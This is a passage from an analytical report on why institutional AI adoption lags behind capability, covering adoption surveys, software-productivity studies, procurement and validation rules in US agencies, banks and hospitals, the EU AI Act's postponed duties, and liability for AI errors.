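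To improve on such a starting point, a forecaster has to identify what will run out and explain why nothing will replace it. People who said in late 2024 that AI progress had hit a wall missed that reasoning models could take over from pretraining. Ord is more specific, giving both a cause and a year. The ECI is one way to check his forecast. He would be right about a slowdown if the record rose by about 9 points a year from 2027, as it did between GPT-4 and o1, instead of the recent 14. A plateau would mean the index stayed almost flat for years.

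## How far does institutional use lag behind what systems can do?

The amount of work organisations hand over to AI has grown much more slowly than the time horizons, and none of these forecasts covers it. Many workers now use AI and say it helps them, but only about a fifth of American firms use it in any business function, and most firms that use it can't identify an effect on earnings.

No survey measures the lag, because researchers would first have to know which of a firm's tasks AI could already do well. A roofing company that doesn't use AI may have little use for it. Researchers therefore have to infer the lag from how many firms use AI, how deeply they use it, and what happens to the extra work it produces.

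### Why adoption figures disagree

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. Until autumn 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that writes its adverts with a chatbot could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. With the new wording, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply a rise from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services.

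The old question also led to reports of a stall. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used it to estimate that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. On the new question, the rate has risen slowly. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) notes that only about 10% of firms answered the Bureau's more detailed questions on AI that winter, so including the firms that didn't respond could change the results.

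Other American surveys from the same winter gave very different numbers:

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI at work every day of the previous week | 12% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workforce at firms that use language models, according to executives | 54% |
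| Workforce at firms that use any AI, according to executives | 78% |

Weighting matters because large firms are few but employ many people. If 99 firms have ten workers each and one has a thousand, and only the large one uses AI, then 1% of firms use AI but that firm employs about half the workers. Allen thinks such differences in whom the surveys sample and what they count are the biggest reason for the gap between 18% and 78%. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggests that firms may report only substantial use to the Census Bureau, while executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

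European statistics show faster growth. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, reports that use among such firms rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Leaving out the smallest firms doesn't fully explain why the British figure is higher than the American one, since 28% of British firms with fewer than ten employees also use AI. The ONS counts any firm that uses at least one AI technology, so its figure may include minor uses that an American firm wouldn't think to mention.

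### Individual gains, flat earnings

McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,719 people in business in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

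Executives elsewhere report even less effect. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a study of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Executives at 69% of the firms said they used AI, but 89% saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. McKinsey's respondents may be more optimistic because their companies are more interested in AI, and because a small saving in one department counts as a contribution to profit.

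Light use explains part of this. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. Even if they got twice as much done in that time, their weekly output would rise by less than 4%. Use within firms is also narrow. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

Some use is also unofficial. The same study found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while the firm itself used it in a business function in 18%. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19% of workers at small businesses said adoption had been driven mostly by staff trying tools on their own, and 11% said it had been driven mostly by their employer. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) examines this split between formal and informal use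 as a possible reason why productivity has risen so little. An insurance clerk who drafts a letter in five minutes instead of twenty saves time, but the customer gets the letter no sooner if it then waits three days for a manager's signature.

### Where the gains get lost

Software is the best place to look for such delays, because developers record nearly every step of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together, they estimated these effects:

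| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which the output of each stage of the work needs human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means that a shortage of either holds back the result. In the simplest case, with equal weights, the model gives

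output = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where X is the code arriving from the previous stage and H is the human effort spent on it, both starting at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21%. Raising X without limit adds only 26%, unless people also put in more effort or AI takes over their part as well.

Human bottlenecks explain only part of the drop. Some of the 17-fold rise in lines of code may come from longer programs that do the same job, as with Anthropic's eightfold rise. The study also covers mostly public projects and leaves out software that companies write for their own use. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't discovered them yet.

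He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm from the inside. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Conditions were unusually good because the firm paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, but pull requests per active developer still took ten months to reach 2.09 times the earlier level. Little changed when the order went out. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing with practice. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

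Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded by letting software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

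An organisation that is willing to change its rules can therefore move a bottleneck. A software firm can decide for itself to have people review fewer changes, but a hospital often can't do the same with prescriptions. AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those started since 2022 compared with about 12% in older ones. The increase in older projects was too small to distinguish from chance.

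### Factories, electricity and the J-curve

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners built factories several floors high around the shafts and put machines where the shafts could power them, even if materials then had to travel back and forth. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else in place, which saved some fuel.

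The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this meant designing new factories, training people to run them, and scrapping old ones that still made money. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. By 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly.

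Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that reorganisation of this kind also distorts the statistics. If an insurer moves ten of its hundred staff from handling claims to redesigning how it handles them, it settles fewer claims and its productivity appears to fall, because nobody counts the new process as output. When the process starts to bring benefits, productivity appears to jump, although part of the jump is the return on that earlier work. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, like the letter J. After correcting for such investments around computers and software, they estimated that the level of US productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

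Flat earnings in 2026 fit the dip in the J-curve, but they would also fit a technology that has little to offer these firms. Evidence that reorganised firms do better would help tell the two explanations apart. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported the largest benefits said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. However, the first group had only 92 people, successful firms may have more money for redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on workflow redesign.

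### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, apply this history to AI and expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building applications and spreading those applications through society, each of which happens at its own pace. For example, a laboratory can release a better model within months, but a company still has to turn it into a product for radiologists, and hospitals then have to change how radiologists work.

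Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest diffusion where mistakes can seriously harm people. In an earlier review of about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, they found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One of their examples shows why caution can be sensible. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital would have been right to wait for independent tests, and its delay would not have counted as adoption lag.

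Measured AI capability has grown faster than adoption. METR's time horizon more than quadrupled in the eight months or so between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, while the adoption rate measured by the Census Bureau rose from roughly 17% to 21% in about seven months. The forecast of decades is much less certain, because it is based on older technologies that were harder to install.

### Does AI need less retooling?

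Critics of the comparison with electricity reply that a factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, while an office worker needs only a web browser. Firms also get AI through software they already have. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) cites an October 2026 report on graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. In that report, 54% of those who used AI did so through features in existing software, such as Microsoft 365, and 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month.

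The speed of adoption supports them. If the British figures follow an S-curve, AI use would rise from 5% to 50% of firms in about six years, compared with about 20 years for electric motors. But the electricity figures measure the share of power that motors supplied, while a firm counts as an AI user if it uses AI for anything. It can use a chatbot to draft emails and leave the rest of the job unchanged, much as a factory could use an electric motor to drive its old shafts. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

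New firms have no old processes to replace. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* shows from payment records that 10% of small businesses founded in 2025 had paid for an AI service within six months, while older firms took years to reach that share. This is partly because few AI services were on sale before 2022. Still, the difference suggests that adoption could speed up as new firms replace old ones, even if the old ones never reorganise.

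AI can also do some of the retooling itself. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because coding agents could build it in-house. This is the best argument that AI will spread faster than electricity did, because electric motors couldn't help design factories. How much time AI saves depends on how much of the retooling is technical.

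### A rollout of 18 months

Take an insurer that needs 18 months to put an AI system for claims into regular use. Programmers need three of those months to connect it to the company's databases. The other 15 go on getting access to records, agreeing a contract, legal and security reviews, training staff and redesigning the process. If the steps follow one another, the insurer could shorten the rollout in several ways:

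| Change | Length of rollout |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| Technical work takes a third of the time | 16 months |
| Technical work is instant | 15 months |
| Other steps take a third less time | 13 months |
| Technical work is instant and other steps take half the time | 7.5 months |

A system that did all the technical work instantly would make the rollout only 1.2 times as fast. A modest improvement in the other steps would save more time. If the insurer did several steps at once, the saving from faster technical work could be even smaller, because the programmers might finish early and wait for the lawyers.

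The best available models keep improving during a rollout. If time horizons double every four months, the horizon at the end of an 18-month rollout is about 23 times what it was at the start. An insurer that goes live with the model it first tested is then 18 months behind, which is a far larger gap in capability than it would be with a slower technology. It can avoid this by switching to a newer model along the way, provided it doesn't have to repeat its tests and reviews each time.

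### What organisations say holds them back

Delays like the insurer's have several causes. Its claims records may sit in old systems that an outside supplier isn't allowed to see and that may not connect easily to new software. Staff may not know how to use AI or may not trust its answers. The AI may cost too much to run. Managers may have to follow approval procedures, or may worry about who pays if the AI wrongly rejects a claim.

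Survey respondents don't generally name rules as the main barrier to using AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that when the Census Bureau asked American firms in 2023 and 2024 why they didn't use AI, the most common answer was that it didn't apply to their business. AI has improved a great deal since then, so some of those firms would probably answer differently now. Among the small-business workers in MH&L's report, 47% named privacy or security as a barrier, 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and 41% mentioned a lack of skills. Privacy is partly a legal matter, but workers may also not want to give a chatbot their customers' details.

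Cost is a barrier mainly at organisations that already use AI. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of it. Those who reported the largest benefits were about three times as likely as others to say costs held back their use of coding agents. Barriers therefore seem to change as a firm adopts AI, from seeing no use for it before trying it, to lacking skills when starting out, to operating costs once the firm relies on agents.

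*How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Six in ten small businesses worried that differing state laws on privacy and AI would raise their litigation and compliance costs. But 66% of the businesses surveyed already used AI, so many of the worried ones must be using it anyway.

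These rankings mostly describe ordinary small firms. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen, and few of them make decisions that a regulator has to approve. The Census Bureau's survey leaves out courts and government offices. Hospitals, banks and insurers are a small fraction of all firms, so even a rule that kept AI out of every hospital would hardly change the rankings.

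## How do approval, procurement and review procedures slow adoption?

Hospitals, banks and government agencies make many of the decisions where AI could do the most good or harm. Before they put a new system into regular use, several people have to approve it based on written evidence. The law requires some of these approvals, and the institutions have added others. Researchers have rarely timed the whole process, so much of the evidence on delay is officials' estimates and industry complaints.

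### Buying AI for a federal agency

Suppose the US Department of Veterans Affairs wants a system that reads benefits claims and suggests decisions. It must first decide how much harm the system could do. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls a use "high-impact" if it could seriously affect, for example, someone's privacy or access to benefits. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before deploying it, and people must oversee it afterwards. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system but must justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB within 30 days.

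A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers procurement. The agency should bring together specialists in fields from cybersecurity to civil rights, and the contract must specify who may use the data and how the agency could switch to another vendor. In December 2025, OMB also told agencies, in M-26-04, to write "unbiased AI principles" into their contracts for large language models.

The system also needs two security approvals if it runs in the cloud. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services once for the whole government, usually based on an independent assessor's tests. A senior official at the agency then grants an authority to operate, which means accepting the remaining risk in writing. The agency can reuse FedRAMP's review but still has to decide for itself, because its data and connections to other systems differ from other agencies'.

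| Decision | Who makes it | Main evidence | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use acceptable? | Chief AI officer | Impact assessment and tests | Varies |
| Which vendor gets the contract? | Contracting officer | Market research and proposals | Up to two years at VA |
| Is the cloud service secure? | FedRAMP | Independent security assessment | Over a year in 2024, later about five weeks |
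| May the system operate here? | Agency's authorising official | Security documents | Varies |

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) attributes the two-year figure to senior VA leaders, who said that contract approval alone can take up to a year. The two-year figure describes a slow case, and GAO chose the 13 purchases it studied for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate a government-wide average. But vendors release new models every few months, so even one year is a long time.

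Agencies can save time by ordering through an existing contract. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. The disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract for an AI planning tool because a new one would have missed its deadlines. However, the old terms didn't let FEMA require further testing after the award. In another purchase, FEMA failed to secure certain data rights, so it couldn't share the system's damage assessments with other federal and state agencies. Slower negotiations might have prevented both problems.

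Some of the delay comes from a lack of staff, which changing the rules would not fix. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that they finished some purchasing tasks late because they had too little access to data scientists and cybersecurity experts.

The 11 federal agencies whose inventories GAO examined reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, but 159 of the 282 were still being planned, bought or developed. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies said that existing federal policies might not account for generative AI or could hinder its use, though GAO did not measure how many projects those policies had stopped.

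### What FedRAMP's reform has achieved

Three agencies told GAO they had waited for FedRAMP authorisations: NASA, VA and GSA, which runs FedRAMP. In 2025 GSA launched FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. A vendor also no longer needs an agency to sponsor it through the process. That requirement was circular for new companies, because agencies were reluctant to commit to a service they could not yet use.

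GSA (2025) reports that the average time for a FedRAMP authorisation fell from over a year in mid-2024 to about five weeks in mid-2025. By July, FedRAMP had completed 114 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year, more than twice as many as in all of the previous year. The 20x pilot had authorised only four services by then, so nearly all of the increase came from faster work under the old rules.

The tenfold gain in speed is probably exaggerated. FedRAMP (2025) gives five weeks as the typical time to review an application in its queue. Before joining that queue, a vendor has to prepare its documents and pay for an assessment, which can take months. If the earlier figure of over a year included that work, GSA is comparing the whole process with its last stage.

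The pilot showed that vendors would apply without a sponsor. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* notes that their submissions ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing", which suggests that reviewers will need some of the time they save to work out what vendors mean. FedTech (2026) reports that 20x gives priority to AI services and fits the security requirements to each use, so a public website needn't meet standards meant for the most sensitive systems. The full version opened in June 2026 and will eventually replace the older process, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

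Faster security reviews help less if purchasing remains slow. Suppose a contract takes 24 months and the security authorisation follows it. Cutting the authorisation from 12 months to five weeks shortens the total from 36 months to about 25. If the agency was already doing both at once, the total stays at 24 months.

### Validating a model at a bank

In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for people independent of a model's development to review it critically. The guidance covered models such as those that predict which borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 and kept the main steps. Validators examine whether the design and data suit the model's purpose, and they compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors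 it in case customers or markets change. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start using the model earlier under tighter limits.

Language models are hard to validate under this procedure. A validator can see how much each missed payment lowers a borrower's score in a traditional credit model, but nobody can trace a language model's answer through billions of parameters in the same way. The vendor also may not reveal what data it used for training. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group for retail banks, complains that smaller banks have too little bargaining power to get even part of the information expected under the 2011 guidance.

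Checking predictions against outcomes is also slow. It takes a year to learn which borrowers default within a year, and by then the vendor may have released three newer models. Validators can test the model on old loans instead, but its training data may include news of what happened next, such as a borrower's bankruptcy. The model would then look better at prediction than it is.

The regulators dealt with this by leaving generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2, reasoning that they are new and changing rapidly. The guidance isn't binding on the models it does cover. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC),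 which supervises national banks, also notes that the OCC's guidance never required small community banks to validate models every year.

No American model-risk guidance calls for banks to validate a chatbot before using it, but they may do so anyway. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* describes a proposal by Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model-risk manager at Citi, to classify every generative AI system as a model and validate it before deployment. American Banker published the argument that existing risk-management expectations still apply because regulators excluded these systems from the guidance only until they could write something more suitable.

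Bank examiners give banks another reason to be careful. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking about vendors, customer data and "kill switches", and one source said AI now came up in every examination. By October they also wanted to know whether banks could limit AI agents and reconstruct the agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that expects these questions will collect the answers before it deploys anything, and collecting them is much of the work of validation.

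In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for supervising banks' use of AI. It has 16 components and imposes no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that scrutiny depends on how much harm a system could do if it failed and how far it acts on its own. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal notes. This could help banks approve harmless uses quickly, if examiners do ask less about them.

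The time that validation adds is hard to estimate. The Consumer Bankers Association blames it for "unwarranted delays" even in low-risk uses but gives no figures. EMARKETER's *Banks' AI adoption is moving faster than their guardrails* cites a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, in which 36.1% of banking professionals named model governance and validation as the main barrier to expanding AI safely. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* finds that 47% of financial technology firms have adopted advanced AI, compared with 30% of established institutions. Lighter supervision may be one reason, but the newer firms also have fewer old computer systems to connect.

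Many banks also lack a procedure for validating generative AI. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that only 18% of the European banks surveyed had standards for this, and 4% had dedicated tools. The number of validations had also risen by more than 10% in a year. McKinsey claims that automation can cut validation time by 30–50%. Banks could also skip validation for their lowest-risk models, as about 30% of the institutions surveyed by ProSight, a financial industry association, already do. About three-quarters of the institutions in that survey fully validate their most important models at least every two years.

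Rushing a review can lead to large losses. In 2012, JPMorgan quickly approved a new model, which involved no advanced AI, of how much one of its trading portfolios could lose in a day. The model roughly halved the portfolio's apparent risk, and the bank went on to lose more than $6 billion on the portfolio. The bank's own investigation later found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look about half as volatile as they were. A careful validator could have found the error in an afternoon.

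### Clearing, testing and paying for a hospital tool

Software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans counts as a medical device in the United States, so its maker needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Most makers of AI devices use the 510(k) route, in which they show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. Some software that advises clinicians needs no clearance, provided the clinicians can check the basis of its advice themselves.

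Even after the tool is cleared for sale, a hospital that wants to use it still has to review its security, connect it to patient records and decide who will respond to its alerts. The hospital may also want to test the tool on its own patients (local validation), because their illnesses and the hospital's scanners may differ from those in the maker's data.

Hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to validate predictive models on their own data. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked them for bias. A large minority had therefore skipped local accuracy checks, which are often listed among the causes of slow adoption.

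The Epic sepsis tool shows why skipping review is risky. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis, and the tool raised an alarm in about 180. Only 22 of those alarms, about one in eight, were correct, so the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. No regulator had cleared it, and researchers found the problem only by testing the tool on a hospital's own data. Epic later revised the tool and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

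The longest measured delays are in payment. *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare Coverage for Novel Technologies* (Sexton et al., 2023) followed 64 new technologies of all kinds. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, took a median of 5.7 years after FDA authorisation to give them even nominal coverage. The process was faster for one of the first AI systems to make a diagnosis without a specialist, which checks for diabetic eye disease. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, and doctors got a billing code for it in January 2021.

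These delays matter less for software that saves a hospital money. Medicare pays hospitals a largely fixed sum for each inpatient stay, so a hospital that uses AI to write discharge letters keeps the savings without needing a billing code. A screening test that finds disease earlier costs the clinic money immediately, while the benefit may go to the patient and a future insurer. Payment rules therefore favour AI that cuts paperwork over AI that improves diagnosis, regardless of which is more capable.

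### Approving one version while the next is on sale

An approval normally covers the version the reviewers examined. Suppose a vendor releases a new model every four months, and an institution reviews one version at a time, always starting with a new release. The institution uses each approved version until it approves another.

| Length of review | Age of the version in use | Average age |
|---|---|---|
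| 1 month | 1–5 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3–7 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 12–24 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 24–48 months | 36 months |

A slow review delays an institution twice. If each review takes a year, the institution waits a year for the first version of an AI system, then keeps using that version for another year while it reviews the replacement. This matters little with medicines, because a pill doesn't change after approval. With AI, vendors often stop offering old models, so the institution may lose the approved version before it finishes reviewing the next one.

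The FDA can approve some device updates in advance, under a power Congress gave it in 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with its device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. Updates within the plan need no new clearance. For example, the maker of the stroke software could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the result only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

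This works well when a company knows what it will change, but not when its product is built on another company's language model. The product's maker can't describe the next version of that model in advance, and the new version may behave in ways nobody expects.

An institution can also keep a set of past cases with known answers and run every new version on it. This takes hours instead of months, but small declines are hard to detect. The institution needs about 430 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, and about 8,000 for a rise from 5% to 6%. Both figures assume separate cases for each version and the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed. A large bank has enough old loan applications for this, but a small hospital may not have enough patients with a rare disease.

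Newer versions need some checking, because a model that is better overall can be worse at a particular job, as Mowshowitz's criticism of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests. An insurer that upgraded automatically might notice the decline only when customers complained.

### Who can refuse, and who has to sign

M-25-22 lists experts in 11 fields, including acquisition, privacy, law and budgeting. If one expert from each field could block a project, and each independently approved 95% of projects, only 57% would go ahead. Not all of them have a veto, and some of the projects they blocked would be bad ones. But adding a reviewer can only lower the number of projects approved, unless the new reviewer's support persuades others.

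Reviewers also have little to gain from approving a useful system. If a security officer approves a system that later leaks patients' records, colleagues will ask who approved it, but if the officer refuses one that would have saved nurses an hour a day, probably nobody will ever know. Even a diligent officer with no hostility to AI therefore has reason to ask for one more document, and an institution that fears having to pay for the system's errors will encourage this caution.

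An agency could make refusal less attractive by asking anyone who blocks a project for a written reason, with a deadline, just as M-25-21 calls for one when a chief AI officer waives a safeguard. Bank regulators are considering something similar for their own staff. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked how examiners can tell unsafe use of technology from "appropriately controlled experimentation". Senator Elizabeth Warren, however, has warned that recent limits on examiners' powers leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks.

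Licensing laws require a qualified person to make some decisions, however good the software is. A doctor or another licensed professional normally has to authorise a prescription, and an engineer often has to seal the drawings for a building. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy on its own, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Such rules let AI prepare the work but limit how much time it can save. If a doctor spends six minutes examining a case and four writing it up, software that does all the writing lets the doctor handle 1.7 times as many cases. Any larger gain requires the doctor to examine each case less carefully, or the law to let the software decide.

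Some states are trying the second option. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews certain routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug, and staff can compare the software's decisions with what doctors would have done.

### The EU's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act puts many of these requirements into one law. It treats AI as high-risk when organisations use it for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who receives public benefits, and when it is a safety component of certain products, including many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also show that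 the system complies before putting it on the market. Providers can assess compliance themselves for most of the listed uses, but medical devices often need assessment by an outside body. An organisation that deploys a high-risk system must assign competent people to supervise it.

The Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, unless the provider described the change in the first assessment. This exception resembles the FDA's change plans and has the same weakness when another company controls the underlying model.

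These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. One reason was that the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to prove compliance before there was an agreed way to measure it.

The high-risk duties therefore can't directly explain why a European company isn't using AI in 2026, but they can still affect what it buys. A bank signing a three-year contract for credit-scoring software now has to ask whether the vendor will meet the requirements by the end of 2027. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of European banks named regulatory complexity as one of their main challenges for the next 12 months. That complexity also includes rules already in force, such as Britain's and the European Central Bank's requirements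 for models, so postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties removes only part of the burden.

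## How do liability rules affect whether institutions use capable systems?

Even an AI system that passes every review can make mistakes that harm people, and somebody has to bear the loss. An institution that expects to pay for a tool's errors will consider that cost before using it. Some legal scholars therefore fear that liability keeps useful AI out of hospitals, while others expect liability to eventually force hospitals to use AI, whether or not doctors want to.

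### Who pays for an error

Suppose a hospital's software reads a brain scan and misses a bleed. The radiologist agrees with the software's result, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. The hospital bought the software from a company that built it on another developer's model.

The patient can sue the radiologist for negligence, or carelessness that causes harm. The court asks whether the radiologist fell below the standard of care, the level of caution it expects. Courts have traditionally based that standard on what other doctors normally do, though some American courts now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. A radiologist who looked carefully and still missed the bleed isn't negligent.

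An employer has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it never tested the software on its own scanners.

Product liability covers the company that sold the software and the developer of the underlying model. In many legal systems, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, because nobody can expect a tool to catch every one. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If it doesn't, the patient has to prove the company was negligent.

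| Rule | What the patient must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The radiologist's carelessness caused the injury | Radiologist, usually through an insurer |
| Employer's responsibility | The same, and the radiologist was an employee at work | Hospital |
| Institution's own negligence | The hospital chose, tested or supervised the tool carelessly | Hospital |
| Product liability | A defect in the tool caused the injury | Seller or developer |

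The patient can sue the seller, the doctor and the hospital at once, so each has reason to blame the others. The seller will point out that a doctor checked the scan, and the doctor will answer that the hospital told everyone to use the software. If none of them was careless and the software wasn't defective, the patient bears the loss.

### Why a safer tool can bring more claims

These rules can discourage an institution from using a safer tool. In a hypothetical example, an institution handles 10,000 cases a year, either with staff alone or with an AI tool.

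| | Staff alone | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 300 | 200 |
| Errors that lead to a paid claim | 2% | 5% |
| Paid claims | 6 | 10 |

The tool prevents 100 errors, but the institution pays four more claims. At $500,000 each, those claims add $2 million, or $200 per case. The institution would still save money if the tool saved more than $200 of staff time per case. Without any such savings, the tool would be cheaper only if it made fewer than 120 errors or its claim rate fell below 3%.

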